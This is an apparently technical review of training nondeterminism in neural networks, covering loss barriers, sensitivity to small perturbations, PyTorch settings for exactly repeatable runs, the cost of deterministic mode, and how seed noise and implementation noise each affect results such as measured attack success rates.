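The L2 distance between two parameter vectors depends on the number and size of the parameters, which makes it hard to compare across networks. Dividing it by the length of one of the vectors, ‖θ‖, gives the normalized (or relative) L2 distance. For two vectors of equal length, this equals √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Unrelated vectors in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so c is near 0 and the normalized distance is near √2, or 1.41.

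Chang and colleagues repeated a full-length training run with the same seed, and the rerun finished at a normalized distance of 1.34 from the original model. Two models with different seeds were 1.42 apart. The rerun's cosine similarity to the original was 0.110, so the shared seed left a small but measurable resemblance. Most of the separation happened early. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the distance was 86% of the distance between models with different seeds, and it reached 94% by the end.

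A loss barrier measures whether two models lie in the same low region, or basin, of the loss. It uses blends of the two models, αθ + (1 − α)θ′, with α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' own losses:

barrier = max over α of { L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) }

If the barrier is about zero, the straight line between the models never rises over a hill. Researchers call such models linearly connected.

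Both distances and barriers can be misleading because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Consider a network with two hidden neurons that computes

f(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Model A's first neuron has w₁ = 1 and a₁ = 1, and its second has w₂ = −1 and a₂ = −1, so the model returns f(x) = x for every input. Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order and computes the same function. As vectors (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂), the models are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). Their L2 distance is 4 and their normalized distance is 2, the largest possible for vectors of equal length. The blend halfway between them has only zeros and returns 0 for every input, so there is a high barrier between the two models.

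Reordering one model's neurons to match the other's before computing the barrier solves this problem. In the example, it brings both the distance and the barrier to zero. Large networks have too many possible orders to check, so matching algorithms search for a good one, and the resulting barrier is an upper limit on the lowest barrier that any order would give. A low barrier after matching shows that the models differed mainly in the order of their neurons, but a high one can mean either that they compute different functions or that the algorithm failed to find the right order.

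### Perturbing a network at different times

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used these measures to find out when training is most sensitive. Their experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a network's initial parameters, either random or pretrained.
2. Train the network for a chosen number of steps.
3. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the copy's parameters.
4. Train both networks to the end in deterministic mode, with the same data order and the same random changes to the pictures.
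5. Measure how far apart the two networks are.

Without a perturbation, the two networks finished exactly identical, so any difference at the end comes from the perturbation.

Ordinary reruns differ in a further way, because new noise arrives throughout training. Kwok and colleagues therefore present their results as a lower bound. Let T(θ, ξ) be the network that results from training with starting parameters θ and noise ξ, let p be the perturbation, and let d be a measure of difference. Then, averaged over the noise,

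E[d(T(θ, ξ), T(θ + p, ξ′))] ≥ E[d(T(θ, ξ), T(θ + p, ξ))]

The two runs have independent noise, ξ and ξ′, on the left side of the inequality and the same noise on the right. The inequality rests on an argument that small differences can grow fast enough to outweigh the noise, and isn't a general theorem. The researchers also checked it experimentally and found that networks that took a single different training step ended with lower barriers than networks that received different noise from that step onward.

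With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01% of the initial weights' scale was enough to produce a large barrier if applied at the start of training. Changing a single weight by a similarly small amount was also enough, although that change is well below hardware noise. Matching the neurons did not lower the barriers, so the researchers conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, not just the same neurons in a different order.

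Sensitivity then fell quickly. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the L2 distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and that the curves for different perturbation sizes were almost indistinguishable. If the simple formula for repeated growth had held throughout, the distance would have grown exponentially, and a perturbation ten times larger would have led to a distance ten times larger. Exponential growth could not have continued for long in any case, because unrelated networks of similar size are only about 1.41 apart in normalized distance. The researchers leave open what determines the rate.

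Training was less sensitive when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start or when the network was wider with fewer layers. Combining the two reduced sensitivity further, but perturbations at initialization still produced barriers. The evidence on batch size is unclear, because the paper's main text describes larger batches as more stable but its appendix links them to higher barriers.

### Pretrained networks

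Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, and Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks could withstand perturbations orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialized ones. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 1% of the initial scale left essentially no barrier.

More pretraining did not always increase stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the 2-million-step checkpoint had the highest barriers. They speculate that it had fitted its pretraining data too closely. OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter language model, also became less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on math problems. One vision transformer given an extra round of training on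 ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as its counterpart without it.

Fine-tuning that is stable in this sense can still end at different parameters. In the ResNet-50 experiment, a perturbation of 0.001% of the initial scale near the start of fine-tuning led to a final L2 distance of 39.4, and one a thousand times larger led to 40.4, with a barrier of zero in both cases. Post-training of language models also diverges quickly. In short tests by Chang and colleagues, the losses of two runs with the same starting model and seed first differed at the third step.

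### When noise still matters

Summers and Dinneen's results appear to contradict the finding that sensitivity falls quickly. They trained groups of 100 ResNet-14 models identically for part of a 500-epoch run, then let a source of noise vary. When the noise began after 50 epochs, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when it was present from the start. Starting the noise later reduced the spread only gradually.

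The two experiments differ both in the noise and in the measure. Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue to the end of training and measured the spread of accuracies. Kwok and colleagues made a single change and mainly measured barriers. Two other studies fill in the remaining combinations:

| | Measured by predictions or accuracy | Measured by barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise continues to the end | Summers and Dinneen: almost the full effect after 10% of training | Frankle and colleagues: no barrier after 3% (ResNet-20) or 20% (ResNet-50) |
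| One perturbation | Jordan: the later the change, the lower the churn | Kwok and colleagues: much lower barriers after 0.5% |

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied networks at various points in training and gave each copy a different data order and different random changes to the images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this design a forked-run experiment. They counted networks as stable if the barrier in the error rate was below two percentage points. When they copied a ResNet-20 at initialization, the error halfway between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. When they copied it after 2,000 of 63,000 steps, the trained copies were linearly connected. Giving late copies a full-length training run made no difference, so the stability did not come from having less time left to diverge.

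This experiment used continuing noise, as Summers and Dinneen's did, yet the barrier disappeared well before the point at which they still found almost the full spread of accuracies. Most of the conflict therefore seems to come from the difference in what was measured, because networks can settle into one basin early and still end up making different predictions. The type of noise also matters, since Kwok and colleagues found higher barriers with continuing noise than with a single different step. The networks and training schedules varied between the studies too, so the table can't exactly separate the effect of the measure from that of the noise.

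The spread of accuracies is also a blunt measure. Jordan found that after long training, runs make nearly independent errors on different test pictures. If a share q of runs misclassifies a picture, two runs disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q), ignoring cases where both are wrong in different ways. The variance it adds to the number of errors is half of that, q(1 − q). With n test pictures, this gives

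standard deviation of accuracy ≈ √(churn / 2n)

For a churn of 10.6% and 10,000 pictures, the formula gives a spread in accuracy of 0.23 percentage points, close to the 0.21 that Summers and Dinneen measured after one-bit changes. Because the spread varies with the square root of the churn, halving the churn would reduce the spread by only 29%. Noise that begins late in training could therefore cause much less churn and still produce most of the spread.

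For attack measurements, predictions are the more relevant measure, because an attack succeeds or fails on particular inputs. A zero barrier between two models doesn't guarantee that the same inputs will work against both. None of these four studies measured attack success, so it isn't known whether runs forked from a shared checkpoint, which take less compute than complete reruns, reproduce the full variation in attack success. There is some evidence that late changes in training can affect safety behavior. Chang and colleagues cite work in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their data and refused differently after identical post-training. However, that change was to the data and was much larger than a rounding error.

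## Making a training run repeat exactly on one machine

A single remaining source of rounding differences can produce a different model, so repeating a run exactly requires removing every source of variation. The procedure below is for PyTorch on one machine with one installed release, which is all that PyTorch's guarantee covers.

### The settings, in order

1. Freeze the versions of PyTorch, CUDA (Nvidia's GPU software), cuDNN and the GPU driver. This removes changes in the kernels themselves.
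2. Seed every generator. `torch.manual_seed()` covers PyTorch on the CPU and all GPUs, `random.seed()` covers Python, and `np.random.seed()` covers NumPy's global generator. Code that creates its own NumPy generator objects has to seed them separately. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` before Python starts also fixes the order in which Python goes through a set of strings. This step removes differences in initial weights, dropout and other intended randomness.
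3. Seed the data loader. A seeded `generator` fixes the shuffling, and a `worker_init_fn` can seed Python and NumPy inside each loading process. This removes differences in the order of the examples and in the random changes to them.
4. Set `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False`. cuDNN then stops choosing convolution algorithms by timing them, although the one it picks may still use atomic additions.
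5. Call `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. PyTorch then replaces nondeterministic operations where it can and stops with an error where it can't. The similar setting `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic` affects only convolutions.
6. Set the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` before starting the program. This removes variation in matrix products when several streams of work run at once.
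7. Fix the batch size, the padding of sequences, and the number of GPUs, CPU threads and loading processes. Switch off any feature that picks a batch size from the free memory. This keeps the sums divided in the same way.
8. Save the state of every generator in each checkpoint, so that an interrupted run can continue with the random numbers it would have drawn anyway.

PyTorch's documentation is inconsistent about the cuBLAS environment variable. An older version of the page on deterministic algorithms requires setting it to `:4096:8` or `:16:8` and warns of an error otherwise. In the forum thread *Why is torch.mm non deterministic?*, an ordinary linear layer triggered that error. The current page doesn't mention the variable, but PyTorch's *CUDA Environment Variables* (2026) still describes it. The two numbers are the size and count of cuBLAS's scratch buffers, so `:4096:8` means eight buffers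 of 4,096 KiB, or 32 MiB in total. That is little memory, so it is safer to set the variable.

Freezing versions matters because an operation that is deterministic by default may become nondeterministic in a later release. In *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user upgraded from version 2.8 to 2.12 and found that some models no longer gave repeatable results. The user traced this to a faster kernel for the embedding layer's backward pass, whose output varied between runs for some input shapes. A PyTorch developer replied that the project guarantees determinism only when the deterministic setting is on, and that the documentation should have listed the operation. An upgrade can also switch an operation to a different kernel without making the operation nondeterministic. Version 2.14, for example, began sending three-dimensional attention inputs to fast kernels, which add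 in a different order from the standard kernel used before (PyTorch, 2026).

In PyTorch's deterministic mode, the option `warn_only=True` replaces errors with warnings. People often use it to get past an operation that has no deterministic version, but it also leaves the fast attention kernels nondeterministic. With `warn_only=False`, two of the three fast kernels switch to a deterministic backward pass, and PyTorch disables the third, the cuDNN kernel. The remaining kernels still produce results that are not bitwise identical to one another, so it is sensible to use `sdpa_kernel` to specify which one is permitted.

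PyTorch 2.10, released in January 2026, extended the deterministic setting to models compiled with `torch.compile` (PyTorch, 2026). In this mode, the compiler does not time alternative kernels, and it uses fixed rules to configure its sums.

Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, is harder to repeat exactly because the model generates some of its own training data. A serving program usually groups requests into batches as they arrive, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that a model's answer to one request can depend on which others share its batch. Different batches can therefore change the training data even if every training kernel is deterministic. The experimenter also has to fix the batches or use batch-invariant kernels, which give the same answer whatever else is in the batch.

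In TensorFlow, `tf.keras.utils.set_random_seed()` seeds Python, NumPy and TensorFlow together, and `tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism()` corresponds to PyTorch's deterministic setting. JAX programs pass the random-number generator's state explicitly between functions, so JAX has no global generator to seed. The flag `--xla_gpu_deterministic_ops=true` sets JAX's compiler to use deterministic GPU operations. JAX programs still need other libraries seeded, shapes fixed and versions frozen, as PyTorch programs do.

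### Checking that the run repeats

To check that the settings make training repeatable, the experimenter runs the complete script twice in fresh processes and, after every step, logs a hash of the parameters, the optimizer's stored values and the random number generator states. The two logs should match on every line.

A third run should then share the GPU with a program that keeps it busy, because an operation that happened to repeat exactly on an otherwise idle GPU may vary on a busy one.

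Short tests can miss rare sources of nondeterminism. If a source has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the result at each step, a 300-step test will miss it 97% of the time, but a run of 70,000 steps will almost certainly diverge. With the embedding error that Zhou and colleagues found, the two runs matched for more than 3,000 steps before diverging.

Hashing can slow training. In their billion-parameter run, Donaghy and colleagues copied the state from the GPUs to the CPU to hash it, which added about six seconds per step. At that rate, hashing would add almost five days to a run of 70,000 steps. They plan to compute the hashes on the GPUs instead, which should remove nearly all of the added time. Hashing only every hundredth step would also save time, but it makes it harder to pinpoint where a divergence began.

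### Common failures

| Cause | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operation with no deterministic version | An error names the operation | Replace it or run it on the CPU |
| `warn_only=True` | A warning appears, training continues and the hashes differ | Set it to `False` and deal with the errors |
| Custom kernel | Usually no warning; the first mismatch is in the kernel's output or gradient | Fix the order of addition inside the kernel |
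| In-place operation on overlapping memory | No warning; the first mismatch is in the tensor it writes to | Copy the tensor first |
| Resumed run | Hashes match until the restart, then differ | Save the missing state |
| Changed device count or batch shape | The new run differs from the old one at once, but repeats itself | Restore the old configuration |

Some common operations still raise errors. PyTorch's list includes the gradient of bilinear resizing, which many image-segmentation networks use, and the running sum `cumsum`, which is listed only for GPUs. Replacing bilinear resizing with a nearest-neighbor version would avoid the error but would change the network under study. Moving only the resizing to the CPU is slower but keeps the network's mathematics the same.

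Nondeterminism in custom kernels is harder to catch, because PyTorch's setting cannot change the order of additions inside them. Developers can often avoid writing their own summation code by using CUB, NVIDIA's library of GPU building blocks, whose sums now repeat on the same GPU by default.

PyTorch's deterministic mode can also hide a bug. By default, the mode fills uninitialized memory with a known value, so a program that wrongly reads such memory gives the same result every time.

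To resume a run exactly, the checkpoint must hold the parameters, the optimizer's values, the position in the data, the learning-rate schedule, the scaling factor that some 16-bit training uses, and the states of the Python, NumPy, CPU and GPU generators. PyTorch 2.14 adds calls that read the generator states on any type of accelerator. It is simplest to save between epochs, because in the middle of an epoch the loading processes may already have drawn random numbers for examples that the network hasn't seen. To test a checkpoint, the experimenter can train for two epochs without a break, then repeat the run from the beginning, saving and restarting after the first epoch. The final hashes should match. If they don't, the first mismatch between the runs shows what the checkpoint was missing. A different mini-batch points to the data position or a loader's generator, and a different dropout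 pattern in the same mini-batch points to a GPU generator.

Differences caused by changing the number of GPUs are easy to mistake for nondeterminism. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) examines this effect for tensor parallelism, which divides single matrix products among several GPUs. Two GPUs each compute half of a long sum and four each compute a quarter, so the partial sums round differently. Each configuration can repeat exactly and still give different results from the other. If a laboratory trains its undefended model on four GPUs and its defended model on eight, the GPU count as well as the defense can contribute to any difference between them, even with deterministic mode on throughout.

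### Record and replay

Seeding requires the experimenter to find every random number generator, including those inside third-party libraries. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (Chen et al., 2022) proposes an alternative, summarized by Hatta, that treats randomness in software separately from nondeterminism in hardware.

Record-and-replay controls the randomness that comes from software. A tool records the random numbers drawn in the first run and supplies them to a later run instead of new ones, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a seed in advance. The replay works only if the later run draws random values in the same order, so a code change that adds one draw can shift all the values after it.

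Replaying random numbers doesn't prevent rounding differences. To remove those, Chen and colleagues used profile-and-patch, in which they searched a run for nondeterministic operations and replaced them with deterministic versions. Together, the two methods exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model, which is a small sample. PyTorch's deterministic mode now makes many of these replacements. Recording random numbers is still useful when a library seeds itself from the operating system and offers no way to set the seed.

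### What deterministic mode costs

The cost of deterministic mode depends heavily on the GPU and the network. In 2021, Zhuang and colleagues measured the GPU time of training in TensorFlow's deterministic mode as a percentage of the time in its default mode:

| GPU | Ten widely used image networks | Six-layer network with filters from 1×1 to 7×7 |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 101–211% | 284–746% |
| V100 | 101–185% | 129–241% |
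| T4 | 101–196% | 117–196% |

The paper's highest figures, "up to 746%, 241%, and 196%", are total times as a percentage of the default, although the paper calls them overheads. The worst case, a small test network with unusually large filters on the oldest GPU, took about seven and a half times as long as the default. On the V100, MobileNet, a network designed for phones, took 1% longer, while VGG-19, an older and heavier design, took 85% longer. The slowdown comes mainly from convolutions, because deterministic mode restricts the library to a few kernels instead of letting it pick the fastest. These times exclude data loading, so a job that spends much of its time waiting for data would slow down less.

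In language models, most of the overhead of deterministic training comes from the backward pass of attention. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic version of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, reduces the throughput of this pass by up to 37.9%, making it take up to about 61% longer. If the pass accounts for a fifth of a training step, the whole step takes up to about 12% longer. Qiang and colleagues consider the overhead of making the other parts of a language model deterministic generally minimal. On Nvidia's H800, the default kernel's gradients varied by up to about 0.0005 between identical passes, while the deterministic kernel's did not vary.

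Much of this slowdown comes from waiting, because the GPU's processors compute parts of the same gradient and must add them in a fixed order. A processor that finishes early sits idle until its turn. Suppose there are n processors and m attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), and each block of work takes time c to compute and r to add. For a model in which each token attends only to earlier ones, Qiang and colleagues estimate the time at about m · n · (c + r) with FlashAttention-3's schedule and m · (n + 1) · (c + r) / 2 with the best possible schedule, which should nearly halve the time. In practice, their schedules made the backward pass at most 1.28 times as fast, partly because signaling between processors takes time and the more complicated schedule can run out of fast memory. A whole layer of a language model sped up by between 2% and 10%.

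PyTorch (2026) took a similar approach in version 2.13, released in July, by working out the order of additions in advance for FlexAttention, its tool for custom attention patterns. The project says this adds almost no overhead for most workloads, and 0.2% for sequences of 32,768 tokens. But that figure is for the function that prepares the attention mask, so it doesn't show how much longer the backward pass takes.

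The slowdown can be larger on CPUs. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Intel warns that making its matrix library always use the same instruction set can more than halve the library's speed.

None of these figures predicts the slowdown for a particular network, but timing a few hundred steps in each mode is quick. Developers of very large models evidently accept the slowdown, since *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end.

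### A repeated run is still one draw

The main objection to making runs deterministic is that repeating one only produces the same model again, so it doesn't make a measured attack success rate any more certain. A script that averages ten such runs without changing the seed will report a standard deviation of zero. That figure is accurate for that seed but doesn't show how the attack performs on other models from the same training procedure.

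Removing implementation noise doesn't necessarily reduce the variation between runs if the seeds still differ. Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several seeds, and the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.10 percentage points both with and without implementation noise. These estimates are rough because each group had only five models, but they show no sign of a large reduction. The experiment didn't measure attack success, though it would be surprising if removing the same noise made attack results much more stable.

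The objection is correct about uncertainty, but deterministic mode has other uses. When an attack result changes after someone edits the evaluation code, deterministic training rules out the model as the cause. A researcher can also use it to regenerate a model whose checkpoint has been lost, or to show a colleague on the same machine that a surprising result came from the published script.

The benefit for controlled comparisons is more limited than it first appears. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with a defense and one without, from the same seed. Deterministic mode ensures that the defense is the only cause of the difference between those two models. But the defense also changes the gradients from the first step, which sets off the same divergence as any other small change, so part of the difference in attack success may have nothing to do with how well the defense works. For success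 rates A₁ and A₂,

Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 · Cov(A₁, A₂)

Training two models with the same seed reduces the variance of the difference between their attack success rates only if it makes the rates rise and fall together. Even a one-bit change at the start can have almost the same effect as a new seed, so the covariance between the rates is probably small when training starts from random weights. If the covariance is zero and each rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A shared seed may help more when both models start from the same pretrained network, where small changes often have less effect.

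The same problem arises when a researcher removes one record from the training data to test whether the model had memorized it. With deterministic mode on, any change in the model's predictions is caused by removing the record. However, removing an unremarkable record could also change many predictions just because the two training runs diverge, so the researcher needs to compare the effect with that of removing other records.

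A practical compromise is to leave deterministic mode on and change the seed for each model. This gives a sample of the variation that seeds cause, and if a model is unusually easy or hard to attack, the laboratory can reproduce it from its seed.

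## Separating implementation noise from seed noise, and the size of each

Training each model with a different seed in deterministic mode shows how much seed noise moves a result, but not how much more the result would move if the arithmetic varied too. To find that out, an experimenter has to train one group of models in which only the seed varies and another in which only the arithmetic varies, then compare the spread within each group.

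### How to separate the sources

Summers and Dinneen give every source of noise its own seed. To measure one source, they train R models with R different values of its seed, keep the other seeds constant, and calculate the standard deviation of the result. Let S₁ be the seed for the initial weights, S₂ the seed for the data order, and S₃ the setting for cuDNN. Then 100 runs with

(S₁, S₂, S₃) = (i, 1, 1), for i = 1, 2, …, 100

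measure the effect of the initial weights. Since cuDNN has no seed, S₃ is only a switch, with 1 for deterministic and 0 for nondeterministic. Repeating (1, 1, 0) measures implementation noise alone, and (i, i, 0) measures all three sources together.

Zhuang and colleagues group the sources into two kinds, which gives four conditions:

| Condition | Seeds | Deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of noise | New for each run | Off |
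| Seed noise only | New for each run | On |
| Implementation noise only | Fixed | Off |
| Control | Fixed | On |

The control must have a spread of exactly zero. If it doesn't, some source of variation remains and is probably affecting the seed-only group too. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found no variation in the outputs of 1,000 graph networks when both training and prediction were deterministic. Zhuang and colleagues found no spread in accuracy either when they trained models with fixed seeds on Google's TPU, a chip designed to do its arithmetic in a fixed order.

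Zhuang and colleagues also used the TPU to isolate the rounding differences that come from shuffling the data. They put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch and changed only their order. Each run then added the same terms to compute the gradient, so exact arithmetic would have produced identical models, but the models made different predictions.

A measurement of seed noise can easily leave out a source of variation by mistake. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models that take both images and text, using three seeds per group. The seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and treats its standard deviations (0.001 to 0.011 on a 0-to-1 scale) as a lower bound. Pham and colleagues' figures for implementation noise may have the opposite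 problem and include more than rounding, because they count parallel data loading as an implementation factor, and it can reorder the training data even when the seeds are fixed.

Comparing spreads takes many more runs than comparing averages. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from R runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2(R − 1)). That is 7% for 100 runs, 24% for ten and 35% for five. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 on each of three types of GPU, with only seed noise present. The standard deviations of accuracy were 0.05, 0.13 and 0.19 percentage points. Seed noise should hardly depend on the GPU, so most of the difference between them is probably due to chance.

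The constant chosen for the fixed seeds can matter too, since the spread with S₂ = 1 may differ from the spread with S₂ = 2. Summers and Dinneen repeated some experiments with other constants and reached the same general conclusions, but training every combination of seeds would have taken far too much compute.

### Results on image classifiers

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 ResNet-14 models on CIFAR-10 for each source:

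| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to pictures | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

In one test, cuDNN changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%, yet over a full training run it had nearly the same effect as replacing every initial weight. The gap between 0.22 and 0.26 is less than two standard errors. Averaging the predictions of two models, which would not help if the models were identical, raised accuracy by 1.76 points when only cuDNN had varied and by 1.82 points when everything had.

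Zhuang and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet. ResNet-50 models had a churn of 14.68% with implementation noise alone and 14.89% with seed noise alone, and the churn with both was at most slightly higher. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.05 points for implementation noise and 0.10 for seed noise, but with five models per group, a twofold difference can easily arise by chance.

Implementation noise had a smaller effect on some small networks. In a three-layer network that Zhuang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it gave standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.31 points, depending on the GPU, while seed noise gave 0.41 to 0.85. This network had no batch normalization, a common layer that rescales values using the averages of the current mini-batch. Adding batch normalization reduced the combined spread from both kinds of noise from 0.86 to 0.30 points, so a network's design can matter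 more than the source of the noise.

Pham and colleagues compared the accuracy of the best and worst of 16 runs. For WRN-28-10, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-100, the largest gap with fixed seeds across 11 combinations of library versions was 2.9 points (77.3% to 80.2%), and the smallest was 1.6 points. With all sources of nondeterminism on, the largest gap across those combinations was 2.8 points. Only about a tenth of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed expected a gap of 2 points or more.

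Fixing the seeds did help with the tiny LeNet networks, which have 7,000 to 108,000 parameters. The gap for LeNet1 fell from 10.8 points to 0.1. In LeNet5's default group, four of the 16 runs failed to learn and ended below 20% accuracy, which Pham and colleagues attribute to unlucky initial weights. None of the fixed-seed runs failed, but their seed was evidently a good one, and a bad one might have made all 16 fail.

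A count of distinct models can't replace these measurements, because distinct models can behave alike. Shanmugavelu and colleagues' 1,000 graph networks were all distinct, but their outputs were almost the same.

### Single classes and small groups

Accuracy on a single class can vary much more between runs than accuracy on the whole test set. In the fixed-seed runs of Pham and colleagues, accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% (8 pictures) to 90.5% (19 pictures), though the test set had only 21 of them. Zhuang and colleagues found that, for ResNet-18, the standard deviation of accuracy on the least stable class was four times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100.

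Much of this follows from the size of the classes. If a model's errors on different pictures are independent, the standard deviation of its accuracy is proportional to 1/√n for n pictures. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, 1,000 per class, so accuracy on a typical class should vary about 3.2 (√10) times as much as overall accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class, which gives a factor of 10. The fourfold figure is close to the factor expected from the sample sizes. The 23-fold figure is well above the factor expected for a typical class, but it describes the most extreme of 100 classes, estimated from ten models.

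Zhuang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as hair color. With both kinds of noise present, the standard deviation of accuracy for older people was up to 3.3 times that for the whole dataset. For men, the standard deviation of the false-negative rate, the share of people with the attribute whom the model misses, was 4.6 times the overall figure. Men with the attribute made up only 0.8% of the training data, and older people with it 2.5%. The researchers conclude that noise affects rare kinds of examples most. But a group that is rare in training is usually rare in the test set too, and a small test group makes any rate noisier, so their comparison doesn't show whether the extra variation comes from rarity in training or from the size of the test group.

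Both explanations matter for attack measurements. An attack's success rate on one target class, or on the few patients with a rare disease, can vary widely between runs while the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

### Measurements on larger models

Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks with fewer than 40 million parameters. Zhuang and colleagues trained each model on a single device, so their results exclude any noise from summing gradients across devices, which large models require. More recent work on larger models has mostly varied the seeds.

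*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) comes closest to the separation design. It trained five language models per condition, each with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, including in a test where only the initial weights changed and the data order was fixed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, was relatively stable.

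Whether such noise changes a conclusion depends on the size of the effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training on artificial data in models with 3 billion parameters, using three seeds. The gains on HellaSwag were large with every seed. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the ordinary models' scores had a spread of 1.6 points, so a test with a single seed could have shown either a gain or a loss.

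Larger models trained from different seeds may also agree more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. During training, the models first became more alike, then quickly less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models went through this last stage faster, and the smaller ones never completed it. Agreement was also weaker for rare words than for common ones. In image classifiers, Summers and Dinneen found that churn fell from 10.7% to 3.8% when they made ResNet-14 eight times as wide, although the wider networks were also more accurate and so had fewer errors that could differ between runs. At every width except the smallest, a one-bit change still had nearly the full effect.

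None of these language-model studies isolates implementation noise. The same-seed reruns by Chang and colleagues isolate it, but they cover only one model family, and the distances between the runs' parameters don't show how much accuracy or attack success varies.

### Why noise sources do not add up

Independent quantities that simply add have variances that add. If the four sources that Summers and Dinneen tested worked this way, the standard deviation with all of them on would be

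√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) = 0.47 points

The measured value was 0.26. Likewise, the two language-model sources above would combine to 0.0105, and the measured value was 0.0082, but this comparison is weak because each condition had only five models.

Two sources of randomness can each produce all of the variance alone, and produce no more together. For example, two people each toss a coin, and the result is 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. The result is 1 half the time, even if one coin is fixed heads up, because the other coin still decides it. The result is predictable only if both coins are fixed.

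The variance of a training result A can be divided in the same way:

Var(A) = V(seed) + V(impl) + V(interaction)

V(seed) is the variance between the average results of different seeds, so it is large if some seeds do better than others regardless of rounding. V(impl) is the equivalent for implementation noise. V(interaction) is the part that depends on the particular combination of seed and implementation noise, as in the coin game. Fixing the seed removes only V(seed), on average, and deterministic mode removes only V(impl). If nearly all of the variance is interaction, neither step reduces it much.

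The interaction is large because training magnifies any early difference, even a single bit, until the runs differ about as much as two runs of that procedure ever do. A second source of noise then adds little. So if such a network did well with one seed, rerunning it with that seed would give about as good a result as using any other.

*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, by Morin and Willetts, compares same-seed and new-seed runs. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.01995 with the same seed and 0.02699 with different seeds. The ratio is 0.74, and the paper concludes that GPU noise accounts for 74% of the standard deviation. But shares should be calculated from variances, because standard deviations don't add. Since 0.74² is 0.55, about 55% of the variance remained when the seed was fixed. That 55% combines V(impl) and V(interaction), which the study can't separate because it had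 no group with seed noise only. The seeds alone might therefore have produced anything from 45% to 100% of the variance.

The 55% figure is also imprecise: with 50 runs in each group, its 95% confidence interval spans about 31% to 96%. A standard deviation of 0.02 in accuracy would be 2 percentage points, around ten times what the other studies found for ResNets on CIFAR-10. The values listed for the loss, 0.0030 and 0.0035, would fit accuracy much better, so the paper may have swapped its two columns. If so, about 76% of the variance in accuracy remained.

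The effects of separate noise sources come closer to adding up when training has less time or ability to magnify differences. Jordan trained networks for 64 epochs and found a standard deviation of 0.158 points from the initial weights alone and 0.160 from all three seeded sources, with 4,000 runs in each group. After four epochs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45. In the linear models of Summers and Dinneen, which don't magnify differences, changing the initial weights gave a churn of 0.5%, while all sources together gave 5.5%. Short fine-tuning runs might behave more like these cases than like full training, so experimenters who fine-tune should measure both kinds of noise before treating one as a substitute for the other.

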